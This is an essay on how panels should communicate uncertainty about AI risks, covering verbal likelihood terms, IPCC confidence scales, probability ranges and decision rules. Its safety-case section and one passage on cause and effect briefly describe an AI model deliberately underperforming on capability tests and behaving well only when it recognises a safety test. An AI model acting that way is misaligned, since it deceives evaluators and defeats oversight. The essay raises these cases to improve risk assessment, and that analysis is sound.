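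Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that the severity of an outcome can also change how people read a term. Dhami and Mandel suggest this is partly because people often soften bad news, for instance by telling a friend that there is "a small probability" of a loss they consider as likely as not. This can lead listeners to judge severe events less probable than mild ones. Context can also have the opposite effect. In research on intelligence analysis, people gave low-probability terms higher values when the terms described a failure than when they described a success. An author who calls both a wave of scams and a pandemic "unlikely" therefore can't be sure that readers will assign them the same probability.

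### When "unlikely" sounds like a dispute

Kent also noted in a footnote that if an important event has a 30% chance, calling it "unlikely" will probably sound far more dismissive than the analyst intends. Recent experiments support this and show that the word can make readers think scientists disagree.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 UK residents read statements containing either "unlikely" or a phrase such as "there is a small probability". Readers took the two to mean similar numbers, 19% and 15% on average. But when they completed a sentence about a possible flood, 91% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 43% of those who saw "a small probability". Participants also imagined a scientist using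 one of the phrases about a 3 °C temperature rise in a televised discussion. When the phrase was "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others on the program, compared with 26% when it was "a small probability".

A later experiment with 802 people compared four ways of reporting the chance that global warming would reach 3 °C. Participants estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with the statement:

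| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 |

The statements contained no information about agreement, so readers inferred it from the wording alone. An AI panel could therefore mislead its readers in either direction. If its members all put a risk at about 15%, "unlikely" could suggest a dispute that doesn't exist. If their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 30%, the same word would be correct for every member, and a reader who suspected a dispute couldn't tell how far apart the estimates were.

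Juanchich and colleagues found that the effect shrank or disappeared when projections went beyond what readers already expected. Their participants were members of the British public, and they call for similar tests on scientists and policymakers. They advise writing "a small probability" instead of "unlikely", which is no less accurate but may affect what people do. In an earlier computer game, players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". Dhami and Mandel note that the more positive wording leads to more precautions, including some against events that never happen.

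### One word for nearly every AI catastrophe

The IPCC scale is a poor fit for severe AI risks because most of the estimates are at the bottom of the scale. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the highest average probability of catastrophe for any of the 24 risks was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities under business as usual. All 24 averages are therefore "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense. Even if each risk were given the narrowest main term that fits, at least 18 would still be "unlikely" and most or all of the others "very unlikely".

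"Unlikely" can cover estimates that differ a hundredfold. Suppose economists give an AI-assisted attack on the power grid a 0.3% chance and computer scientists give it a 30% chance. Both groups could call the attack "unlikely", but if both expect it to cost $1 billion, the expected harm is $3 million for the economists and $300 million for the computer scientists.

The intelligence scales would separate these two groups, but they have the same problem at lower probabilities. The British term "remote chance" covers both 0.05% and 5%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that is the difference between 500 and 50,000 expected deaths. The US scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, where some experts put the gravest risks.

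Separate bands can also exaggerate small differences. On the US scale, the panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks, 21%, is "unlikely", while its average for power centralization, 18%, is "very unlikely". The averages differ by only three percentage points, and both 95% intervals cross the 20% boundary between the terms. A minister who saw only the words would conclude that the panel was clearly less worried about power centralization.

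A scale for AI risk could use finer bands at the bottom, each covering about a factor of three (10–30%, 3–10%, 1–3%, 0.3–1% and so on). Dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization would then share a band, while the two groups in the payments example, at 0.1% and 1.9%, would fall into different ones. But the bands would need numbers as labels, because authors would soon run out of words for them. Dhami and Mandel report that the average person uses no more than about ten probability terms, and that readers take terms meant for chances below 10% to mean much higher ones. Few people could say whether "remote" is rarer than "exceptionally unlikely".

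Odds are an alternative, and Kent thought in them. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. They can be confusing, because "one in four" means 25% while "one to four" means 20%. For rare events, counts out of the same total may be easier, such as 1 in 1,000 for one group of experts and 19 in 1,000 for the other. Readers can then see the ratio between the groups without arithmetic.

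### Plain numbers and false precision

If the bands need numbers anyway, authors could drop the words and report plain probabilities. The usual objection is that "2%" sounds like a measurement when it may be an educated guess. The UK Government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them seem too precise. The objection is at least as strong for AI catastrophes, which have no track record.

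Replacing a number with a word hides the expert's estimate without improving the evidence behind it. Readers then supply their own estimate, which will often be further from what the expert meant than the number was. An author can show that an estimate is rough by writing "about 2%" and saying what it is based on.

Experiments also suggest that false precision is less dangerous than it seems. Dhami and Mandel review research in which forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into coarser categories, so the finer distinctions contained real information. In another study, numerical probabilities made national security officials more willing to look for more information, without making them overconfident or leading them to riskier decisions. Words don't seem to help people who are bad with numbers either, since those readers also have more trouble telling probability terms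 apart.

Using numbers can also help experts keep people's trust. When an event happened after a forecast of "unlikely", people lost more trust in the forecaster than when the forecast had been "20%". Numbers are also easier to combine than phrases like "very unlikely" and "unlikely", which have no rule for multiplying them. For example, if criminals have a 10% chance of obtaining a tool and a 20% chance of using it successfully once they have it, the chance that they do both is 2%.

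Dhami and Mandel also describe a "preference paradox" in which most people would rather give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. This may be partly because words give the writer more flexibility. IPCC authors have admitted choosing terms to suit policymakers' demand for information they can act on. Numbers would make such choices easier to notice and would later let others check the author's record.

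The evidence on rounding comes largely from geopolitical forecasts that researchers could check against what happened, so it doesn't show that experts can tell a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 3% chance. Dhami and Mandel accept that precise estimates may misrepresent complex problems, and that a numerical range may then be best. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise prefer a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, to a likelihood word whenever authors know enough to give either.

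Panels that want to keep likelihood words because officials are used to them should put the number first, as in "20% (unlikely)". Dhami and Mandel report that forecasters who wrote the word first lost more credibility after an error, and that their readers were more prone to associate "unlikely" with extreme outcomes. If a panel is split, each group needs its own number.

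## Confidence levels based on evidence and agreement

An estimated 1% chance of a payments attack could rest on thousands of records or on a single laboratory test, and a likelihood word doesn't show which. To show the difference, the IPCC can also rate its confidence in a finding on a second scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong the evidence is and how far the research agrees.

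### How authors choose a level

A team assessing the claim that criminals use AI-generated voices to defraud companies would first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, under the rules that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for the IPCC in 2010. The rating depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, which can include theory, data, models and expert judgment. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. Police records, banks' loss figures and experiments on whether employees recognize a fake voice would be three such lines, but ten articles about the same fraud would count as one.

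Next, the team rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings put the finding in one of nine cells on a grid, and the cell determines what the team should report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |
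| Low agreement | The two ratings only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability, if possible |

In the bottom left cell, the team writes "limited evidence, low agreement" and gives no confidence level. It also reports only the evidence and agreement ratings if it can't settle on a confidence level in an "if possible" cell.

Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula combines them, so two teams that rate both the same can choose different confidence levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they are reporting them.

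The team adds a likelihood only if it can justify a number. If it knows that fake voices increase fraud but not by how much, it should give only a confidence level. If banks' records support an estimate of how many companies will lose money this year, and the team's confidence is high or very high, it can give a probability and leave out the confidence level. An IPCC finding described only as "likely" therefore has at least high confidence, though a reader who doesn't know the rule could assume that confidence hadn't been assessed.

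Finally, the team has to write a "traceable account" in the chapter, explaining how it judged the evidence and agreement. An official who doubts a rating can look up the reasons there, but this requires someone on the staff to have time to read the chapter.

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* that the rules are clearer about evidence than about agreement. The IPCC's earlier guidance described agreement as the level of concurrence in the literature, which isn't the same as agreement among experts. If computer scientists have written nearly all the papers on a hazard, there may be little disagreement in the literature even though most economists would reject its assumptions. Consistency also counts toward the evidence rating, so conflicting studies can lower a finding's ratings for both evidence and agreement.

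### Why the scale lost its numbers

Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for its third assessment. According to the chapter *Uncertainty*, they advised authors to express each kind of doubt in a way that suited it. Each chapter team interpreted this advice in its own way, and Working Group III didn't adopt it. For the fourth assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued new guidance to help authors treat uncertainty consistently, but each working group could still choose among several approaches.

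At the time, confidence levels had numerical meanings, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance that a finding was correct. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. According to the IPCC's summary of the review, authors should not use the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. For example, an 8 in 10 chance that "AI will damage democracy" would mean little unless the authors said what would count as damage. The council wanted all three working groups to rate evidence and agreement, as Working Group III already did, and to add probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence.

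In guidance completed that November, Mastrandrea and colleagues kept the five confidence levels but removed the numbers, and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability. This avoided false precision but made the levels harder to check. When "high confidence" meant 8 in 10, a critic could in principle collect old findings at that level and see whether about 80% had held up, but the revised levels give no expected share to compare with the results.

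The common rules did not always make the reports clearer either, as Future Earth's *Medium confusion* observed when part of the fifth assessment came out in 2014. The IPCC still kept them for the sixth assessment and seems to be using them for the seventh. When 240 experts met in December 2024 to plan the seventh, uncertainty language was not among the 12 cross-cutting topics that the IPCC (2025) listed. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing written for two IPCC workshops but not endorsed by the IPCC, still refers readers to the 2010 guidance. Expert review of Working Group I's first draft began in August 2026.

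Skea and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could learn from GRADE, a system for judging how certain a body of evidence is, which is widely used in medicine. Reviewers typically look for five problems:

- bias in the studies
- inconsistent results
- indirect evidence, such as a trial on different patients from those the doctor wants to treat
- imprecise estimates
- a tendency for journals to publish only striking results

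*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, outlines several ways to connect the two systems. Indirectness deserves its own rating in AI research because even careful, consistent laboratory tests of today's models can be indirect evidence about what later models will do in the world.

### Two readings of confidence and likelihood

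In 2013 the IPCC estimated how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It called a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C "likely" with high confidence, and a value above 6 °C "very unlikely" with medium confidence. "Very unlikely" already means a probability of 0–10%, so what "medium confidence" adds is unclear.

IPCC authors disagree about how confidence relates to likelihood. Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some authors treated the two scales as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood estimate. For the first group, "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same degree of belief, and the choice between them depends on whether the evidence is numerical. For the second group, likelihood is the result of a calculation, and confidence is how much they trust that result. For example, a model could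 give an outcome a 95% probability, but readers could still have low confidence in the result because the model leaves out an important process.

Whether authors treat likelihood and confidence as separate scales affects the wording a minister reads. Suppose an outcome is "very likely" according to a model that the authors suspect is too simple. They might weaken the finding to "likely" if they see the scales as interchangeable, or keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence" if they see them as distinct. A minister who doesn't know which approach they took can't tell whether the likelihood already allows for their doubts about the model.

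The 2013 findings on warming also seem to conflict. The IPCC had high confidence that there is at least a 66% chance the value lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. This implies at most about a one-third chance that it exceeds 6 °C, which should therefore have high confidence too. Yet the IPCC had only medium confidence in its finding about values above 6 °C.

Kause and colleagues discuss a proposal that would resolve the conflict by linking confidence to the width of the probability range. Wide ranges are easier to defend, so the same evidence can support a wide range with high confidence and a narrower one, which must fit inside it, with medium confidence. For example, the IPCC could have high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is below one-third, and medium confidence that it is below 10%.

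A panel assessing the payments attack could use the same method:

| Confidence | Probability this year | Expected harm if the attack would cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.6–2% | $6–20 million |
| High | 0.1–5% | $1–50 million |

If full protection costs $5 million, it is worth buying anywhere in the medium-confidence range, but not at the bottom of the high-confidence range. A minister might accept medium confidence for a cheap, reversible measure. For a costly, permanent one, such as rebuilding the payments network, the minister might want the benefits to exceed the cost across the whole high-confidence range.

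However, the method can hide a split among experts. If five experts put the probability at 0.1% and five at 1.9%, the panel could report high confidence in a range of 0.1–1.9%. That sounds as if all ten agree on the range, when none of them chose a value between its ends.

Readers would also need an explanation, because they tend to link confidence and width the other way. Kause and colleagues asked experts who were contributing to IPCC reports what probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely" at two levels of confidence. The experts gave ranges about 3 percentage points wider for "medium confidence" than for "high confidence", and moved them closer to 50%. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell within the IPCC's definition of the term:

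| Phrase | Answers within the IPCC's range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

"Likely" officially means the same probability at either confidence level, so many experts evidently let the confidence level change the probability they took it to mean. If people who write IPCC reports do this, ministers probably will too.

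US intelligence agencies try to prevent the confusion by separating the two judgments. Under the directive *Analytic Standards*, analysts may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Instead of "an attack is very unlikely (low confidence)", an analyst would write: "An attack this year is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single test." The second version is longer, but the reader learns what the low confidence refers to and why it is low.

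### How disciplines use the scales

The working groups' different ways of expressing uncertainty in the fourth assessment largely matched the kinds of research they assessed. Working Group I, for example, could express numerical results from models as likelihoods.

These differences persisted after all three groups adopted the same guidance. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming had authors from every working group, but a single chapter contained 71% of its likelihood terms. That chapter's team included 42% of the report's authors with Working Group I experience. A reader comparing chapters could mistake this difference in habits for a difference in how much scientists know.

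Kause and colleagues surveyed contributors to the sixth assessment and its special reports in 2018, and asked how often they followed the guidance on confidence:

| Discipline | Follow it "always" or "very frequently" |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 69% |
| Social sciences | 53% |
| Life sciences | 52% |
| Engineering | 50% |

Only 16 physical scientists answered this question, so their figure is rough. Experts from all disciplines found the guidance about equally clear and useful, which suggests that the social scientists and engineers understood it but had fewer occasions to apply it. One respondent wrote that choices, values and perceptions were being "shoehorned" into the confidence language. Another asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" That question is about a whole approach to economics, and it can't be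 answered by counting the papers that agree.

Experts also interpreted the grid in their own ways. Kause and colleagues showed them seven combinations of evidence and agreement and asked which confidence level, if any, they would assign to each. For low evidence and low agreement, only 12% declined to give a level, although the official rule is to report the two ratings alone. For robust evidence and low agreement, 14% declined. Overall, the experts' confidence levels depended slightly more on the amount and quality of evidence than on agreement.

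One expert refused to combine the ratings, writing that evidence and agreement can't be "squashed into a single confidence statement". IPCC authors often report the two ratings separately in the chapters, but rarely in the summaries that governments read. In the summary of the IPCC's 2019 report on land, 94% of the uncertainty terms were confidence levels and only 1.5% were ratings of evidence and agreement. In the summary of that year's report on oceans and ice, the figures were 98.5% and 0.5%. Some chapter teams deliberately used the separate ratings in the text and converted them to confidence levels for the summary, which removed the only terms in the scale that refer directly to disagreement.

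### What "medium confidence" would mean for AI

Two teams could reasonably report "medium confidence" for different reasons. Suppose both are assessing whether criminals could use AI to halt card payments for a day. The first team has limited evidence but high agreement, because it has found only one good laboratory test, and everyone who has written about the test accepts its result. The second has robust evidence but low agreement, because it has found dozens of careful studies, but security specialists and economists draw opposite conclusions from them.

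A government should respond differently in each case. After reading the first report, it could pay for more tests, since a few new results might change everyone's mind. After the second, another study of the same kind would probably add to the dispute, so officials would do better to ask the specialists and economists which assumption divides them and what result would persuade either side.

Reporting the two ratings separately preserves this distinction. Three findings about real AI hazards might look like this:

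| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI-generated media in scams | Robust | High | High or very high |
| AI will reduce total employment by 2030 | Medium | Low | Low or medium, if any |
| AI misalignment will cause a catastrophe by 2030 | Limited | Low | None |

These ratings are illustrative, but they fit recent assessments. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust and report that economists disagree about employment. Misalignment was among the risks that experts disagreed about most in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

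Under the IPCC's rules, the misalignment finding would have no confidence level. That is honest, but it could keep the finding out of a summary in which nearly every statement has one. IPCC authors tend to choose well-supported findings for their summaries, partly because space is short and governments ask why they should read about uncertain findings. An AI panel that did the same would report scams in detail and say little about the hazards that could do the most damage.

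Giving the finding "low confidence" could also mislead readers, who might take "low confidence that misalignment will cause a catastrophe" to mean that a catastrophe is improbable. But if the evidence is poor, a panel may have just as little confidence that there won't be one. It can avoid this confusion by making the estimates the subject of the sentence: "Experts' estimates of this risk range from below 1% to above 30%, and the evidence for all of them is limited."

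Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest rating a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another, which suits hazards of this kind. A panel might have high confidence that a model able to recognize safety tests could behave well only during them, but low confidence about how soon developers will build a model that does this reliably enough to cause a disaster. Officials could then prepare better tests without waiting for experts to agree on when such a model will arrive.

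Separate ratings for evidence and agreement only partly pass the disagreement test, because "low agreement" is no more specific than "experts disagree". The evidence rating can also hide disagreement. If computer scientists rate a set of laboratory tests as robust evidence and economists rate it as limited, a chair who settles on "medium evidence" is averaging two opinions about what counts as evidence. If each discipline filled in its own grid, the report could read, "Computer scientists rate the evidence as robust, and economists rate it as limited because it comes only from laboratories." This is one line longer than "medium evidence", but an official reading it would know what to ask next.

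### Confidence in an AI safety case

The same problems arise when a company decides whether to release an AI model. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases.

The main claim might be that a model can't give criminals significant help with cyberattacks. It could rest on three others:

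1. The model failed the test tasks.
2. The tasks cover the skills that a real attack requires.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Suppose reviewers are 90% sure of each of the three claims an argument depends on. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from 70%, when no two claims can be false together, to 90%, when the claims are either all true or all false. An executive who reads "high confidence" beside every claim could easily miss that the argument has up to a 30% chance of failing. The IPCC's confidence levels can't be used for this calculation because they aren't numerical.

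The executive therefore needs a judgment on the whole argument as well as its parts, and should be able to see which claim is weakest. Safety engineers call a reason for doubting a claim a "defeater". In this example, evidence that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests would be a serious defeater. A page for the executive could list each unresolved defeater, the work needed to settle it, and how long that would take.

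If two of six reviewers think the model was hiding its ability, the page should include that split and the two reviewers' reasons. If it gave only "medium confidence", the executive would have to choose between release and delay without knowing that another round of tests might settle the dispute.

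## Probability ranges and what their ends mean

A panel that finds "2%" too precise and "low confidence" too vague can report a range such as "1–20%". Officials can easily misread the range, because its ends might show how unsure one expert is, how precisely a survey measured an average, or how much the experts disagree.

### Four ranges that look alike

Reports use "x to y%" for at least four different things:

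| Example | What the ends mean | What could narrow the range |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's interval for a quantity: "AI will replace 2–10% of clerical jobs by 2030" | The expert is, say, 90% sure that the share will fall between them | Better data on jobs |
| One expert's imprecise probability: "The chance of a payments attack this year is 1–20%" | The lowest and highest probabilities that the expert thinks the evidence allows | Better evidence about attackers |
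| A statistical interval around a panel's mean: "The average answer was 20% (95% interval 15–25%)" | Roughly how far the average could have moved by chance if other experts had taken part | More experts |
| The spread between experts: "Answers ranged from 1% to 60%" | The lowest and highest answers | Experts changing their minds |

In 2030, statisticians will be able to count the lost clerical jobs and check whether the expert's interval contained the number. They can't check a probability of 1–20% this way, because the attack will either happen or not. Only the spread between experts shows disagreement, but a reader could think any of the four ranges does.

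### More experts, same disagreement

Suppose 100 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their average is 20%, and the standard deviation, which measures how far their answers spread from the average, is 25 percentage points. To get a 95% interval for the average, a statistician divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of experts and multiplies by 1.96. This gives 25 ÷ 10 × 1.96 = 4.9 points either way, so the reported range is about 15–25%.

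With 400 experts who disagree just as much, the margin falls to about 2.5 points and the range narrows to about 18–22%. With 10,000 experts, the margin would be half a point. The standard deviation is still 25 points in both cases. A minister who mistakes 18–22% for the range of expert opinion will think the panel is almost unanimous, and a larger survey would make this misreading worse by narrowing the range further.

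Saeri and colleagues published an average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval of 16.9–26.4%. If all 120 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk rated it, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 26 points. That is larger than the average, and no answer can be below zero, so many experts were probably well below the average and a minority far above it. For example, if 96 experts had answered 8% and 24 had answered 75%, the interval would have been almost the same, but no expert's answer would have fallen inside it.

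The paper calls its intervals "confidence" intervals, and its supplement calls them "credible" intervals. A layperson couldn't tell from either word that the interval describes an average. The paper could prevent this confusion by also reporting the shares of experts who answered below 5% and above 50%.

### One expert, many probabilities

The survey required experts to give exact probabilities, so an expert who thought the evidence fitted anything from 1% to 20% couldn't report that range. Philosophers and statisticians call such a judgment an imprecise probability. Two of the best-known advocates of using imprecise probabilities are Isaac Levi, who wrote *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, and Peter Walley, who published a book on the subject in 1991.

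Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example of evidence that seems to call for a range, although he rejects that conclusion. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then more toothpaste. You have no statistics on such bags, so any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a range such as 10–80% seems more honest. Thin evidence doesn't always call for a wide range, though. You probably know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is clearly about right.

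The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a probability range as an imaginary committee inside one person's head. Each member has an exact probability that fits the evidence, and the ends of the range are the lowest and highest of these. A reader could easily confuse one doubtful expert's range with that of a real committee of confident experts who disagree. An official could ask the doubtful expert what evidence is missing, but would have to ask the committee why its members read the same evidence differently.

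The ends can be defined more exactly as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the payments attack happens this year. In Walley's approach, an expert whose range is 1–20% would buy the ticket for anything below $1 and sell it for anything above $20. Between those prices, the expert isn't committed to either buying or selling. The same range implies a probability of 80–99% that no attack will happen. Unlike a 90% interval, the range comes with no stated chance that a "true" probability lies inside it.

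Levi also distinguished between people who have an exact opinion but can't express it and people who find that the evidence supports no exact figure, however carefully they reflect. A panel's organizers can help the first group by asking better questions, but they should print the second group's ranges.

### Acting on 1–20%

Suppose the payments attack would cost $1 billion and full protection costs $50 million. Protection is worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 5%, but the expert's range is 1–20%.

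| Choice | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy protection | $50 million | $50 million |
| Do nothing | $10 million | $200 million |

A minister who acts on the upper end buys the protection, which wastes $40 million in expectation at worst and saves $150 million at best. But the same policy would treat an unstudied hazard with a range of 0.1–20% like one that experts firmly put at 19–20%. A government with dozens of poorly understood hazards could soon run out of money. Relying on the upper end is also cautious only when the range describes a harm. It would be optimistic if the range described the chance that a new safety measure works.

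Acting on the lower end means doing nothing. This avoids spending on speculative fears, but it could leave the country with an expected loss of $200 million. It also gives companies that profit from a hazard a reason to limit the evidence about it, because limited evidence keeps the lower end low.

Waiting for evidence makes sense if the evidence could settle the decision. Suppose investigators search criminal forums for a working attack tool. They are ten times as likely to find one if an attack is coming as if it isn't, and ten times as likely to find nothing if no attack is coming. Under Bayes' rule, the minister multiplies the odds at each end of the range by ten if they find a tool and divides them by ten if they don't. If they find one, the range moves from 1–20% to about 9–71%. The new range is much wider, but the decision is easier because protection is now worth buying. If they find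 nothing, the range falls to about 0.1–2.4% and the minister can save the money.

A weaker study, with results only twice as likely in one case as in the other, would produce a range of 2–33% or 0.5–11%, depending on the result. Both ranges still include the 5% threshold, so before paying for a study, the minister should ask whether any possible result would move the whole range to one side of it.

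If an expert starts with a range of 0–100%, no study can narrow it. After any amount of ordinary evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero, a probability of 100% stays at 100%, and the values in between still fill the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this problem "belief inertia". An expert who claims complete ignorance has to rule out the extremes before new evidence can narrow the range.

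If the risk is constant through the year, waiting three months also leaves the country with a 0.25–5.4% chance of an attack, and an expected loss of $2.5–54 million. The upper end of that loss is more than the protection costs. A cheap temporary measure, such as a lower limit on large transfers, might reduce the loss while the investigators work.

### Do wide ranges permit any decision?

The minister could cite the high end of the range to defend buying protection, or the low end to defend refusing it. Critics conclude that wide ranges either keep decision-makers from acting or let them do as they like.

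Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows how much a range can still rule out. A coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and a player has to choose one of six bets. In dollars, they pay:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.12–2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.20–2.88 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.28–2.70 |
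| 4 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.25–2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93–2.78 |

He compares five rules:

- **Worst case:** choose the bet with the highest lower end, which is bet 5.
- **Best case:** choose the bet with the highest upper end, which is bet 2.
- **E-admissibility,** which Levi favored: keep every bet that is best for at least one probability in the range. This leaves bets 1, 2 and 3.
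- **Maximality,** which Walley favored: drop a bet only if some other bet beats it at every probability in the range. This leaves bets 1, 2, 3 and 5.
- **Interval dominance:** drop a bet only if its upper end is below another bet's lower end. This leaves every bet except 4.

All five rules reject bet 4, even though the range is 42 points wide. The last three also leave fewer options as better evidence narrows the range. The worst-case and best-case rules usually pick a single option even in complete ignorance, which is convenient but can hide how little anyone knows.

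With only two options, Levi's and Walley's rules always permit the same choices, and both let the minister either buy protection or refuse it. More options can help. A player who could put a fifth of the stake on bet 2 and the rest on bet 3 would get $2.40 whichever way the coin fell, which beats bet 5. A government can sometimes do the same by splitting its budget between measures that suit different ends of the range.

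Elga's objection concerns decisions made one after another. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is 10–80%. With bet A, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%. With bet B, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 40%. Your range extends past both thresholds, so permissive rules such as Levi's let you refuse both bets, even though taking both would guarantee you $5. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never refuse both, and so would always have exact probabilities.

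A ministry could make the same mistake. In March it might reject a measure that is worthwhile only if attacks are common, citing the lower end of the range, and in April reject another that is worthwhile only if attacks are rare, citing the upper end. Adopting both might have left the country better off whether attacks turned out to be common or rare.

The ministry could avoid this by always using the midpoint of the range. But as Elga points out, someone who treats 10–80% as 45% will bet exactly like a person who said 45%, so the range no longer has a purpose.

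Levi accepted that his rule can permit refusing both bets, and he didn't think people must use the same probability in every decision. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and others pointed out that one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). For example, someone who follows the worst-case rule and plans ahead will take both bets, because they will see that the pair guarantees $5 and that taking Bet A therefore makes Bet B attractive.

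Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and warn that the stricter rule gives odd results in other cases. But when Bradley considered in a thesis how such rules might apply to climate policy, he reached "largely negative" conclusions.

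The two-bets problem is a good reason for governments to consider related measures together and to choose a decision rule before they see the range. It is a weaker reason for experts to give a single figure, because a precise number doesn't supply the missing evidence. With a single figure, the expert chooses between 1% and 20% instead of the minister, and voters can't see that choice.

### How readers fill in a range

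A range doesn't show which values inside it are more plausible. A reader who considers every value between 1% and 20% equally plausible will average them to 10.5%. A reader who assumes that most of the probability lies near the bottom might arrive at an average of 3%. If the threshold for buying protection is 5%, the first reader would buy it and the second wouldn't.

In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that people differ substantially in how likely they assume the different values in a range are. Their assumptions were similar whether the range described a probability or an outcome, such as a number of lost jobs. In the experiment *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume that all values in the range were about equally likely.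 That assumption is usually wrong for a statistical interval around a mean, because values near the middle fit the data better than those at the ends.

Readers may also interpret a range in the way that suits them. In the two studies in *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), people's motivations and worldviews affected how they thought the values were distributed within an ambiguous range. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for numeracy and fluid intelligence, so better-educated officials may show it too. A minister who dislikes regulation could read 1–20% as "probably about 2%", while a colleague who favors it reads "perhaps 15%", and each could believe that the experts agree with them.

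The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A report could therefore give the range as "1–20%, with values near 3% the most plausible" if the expert thinks so. If the expert has no view on which values are more plausible, the report should include that.

Experts may worry that a range will make them look incompetent, but studies of mock intelligence forecasts offer some reassurance. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people who judged a forecast in hindsight tended to blame its source less, and consider the source more credible, if the forecast had given a range instead of a single figure. These benefits also give cautious experts a reason to make their ranges too wide. In one of the paper's three studies, participants found ranges more useful for decisions when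 the probability was high but single figures more useful when it was low, as it is for many AI disasters.

### Ranges in AI risk assessment

Some recent proposals for assessing AI systems use ranges from the start. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Assessors trace the steps from a feature of an AI system to a harm in society, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. The authors argue that bands suit new and rare events better than exact probabilities do, because no accident records exist to support exact figures.

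Broad ranges become broader when assessors combine them. Suppose criminals have a 10–100% chance of obtaining an attack tool, and a 1–10% chance of using it successfully once they have it. The chance that they do both is 0.1–10%, so two tenfold ranges produce a hundredfold one. If the loss would be $1–10 billion, the expected harm ranges from $1 million to $1 billion. That is too wide for a finance ministry to set a budget from, but the calculation shows how much it would help to study one step, which a single figure for the whole chain would hide. For example, if investigators established that criminals have about a 50% chance of obtaining the tool, the chance that they do both would narrow to 0.5–5%.

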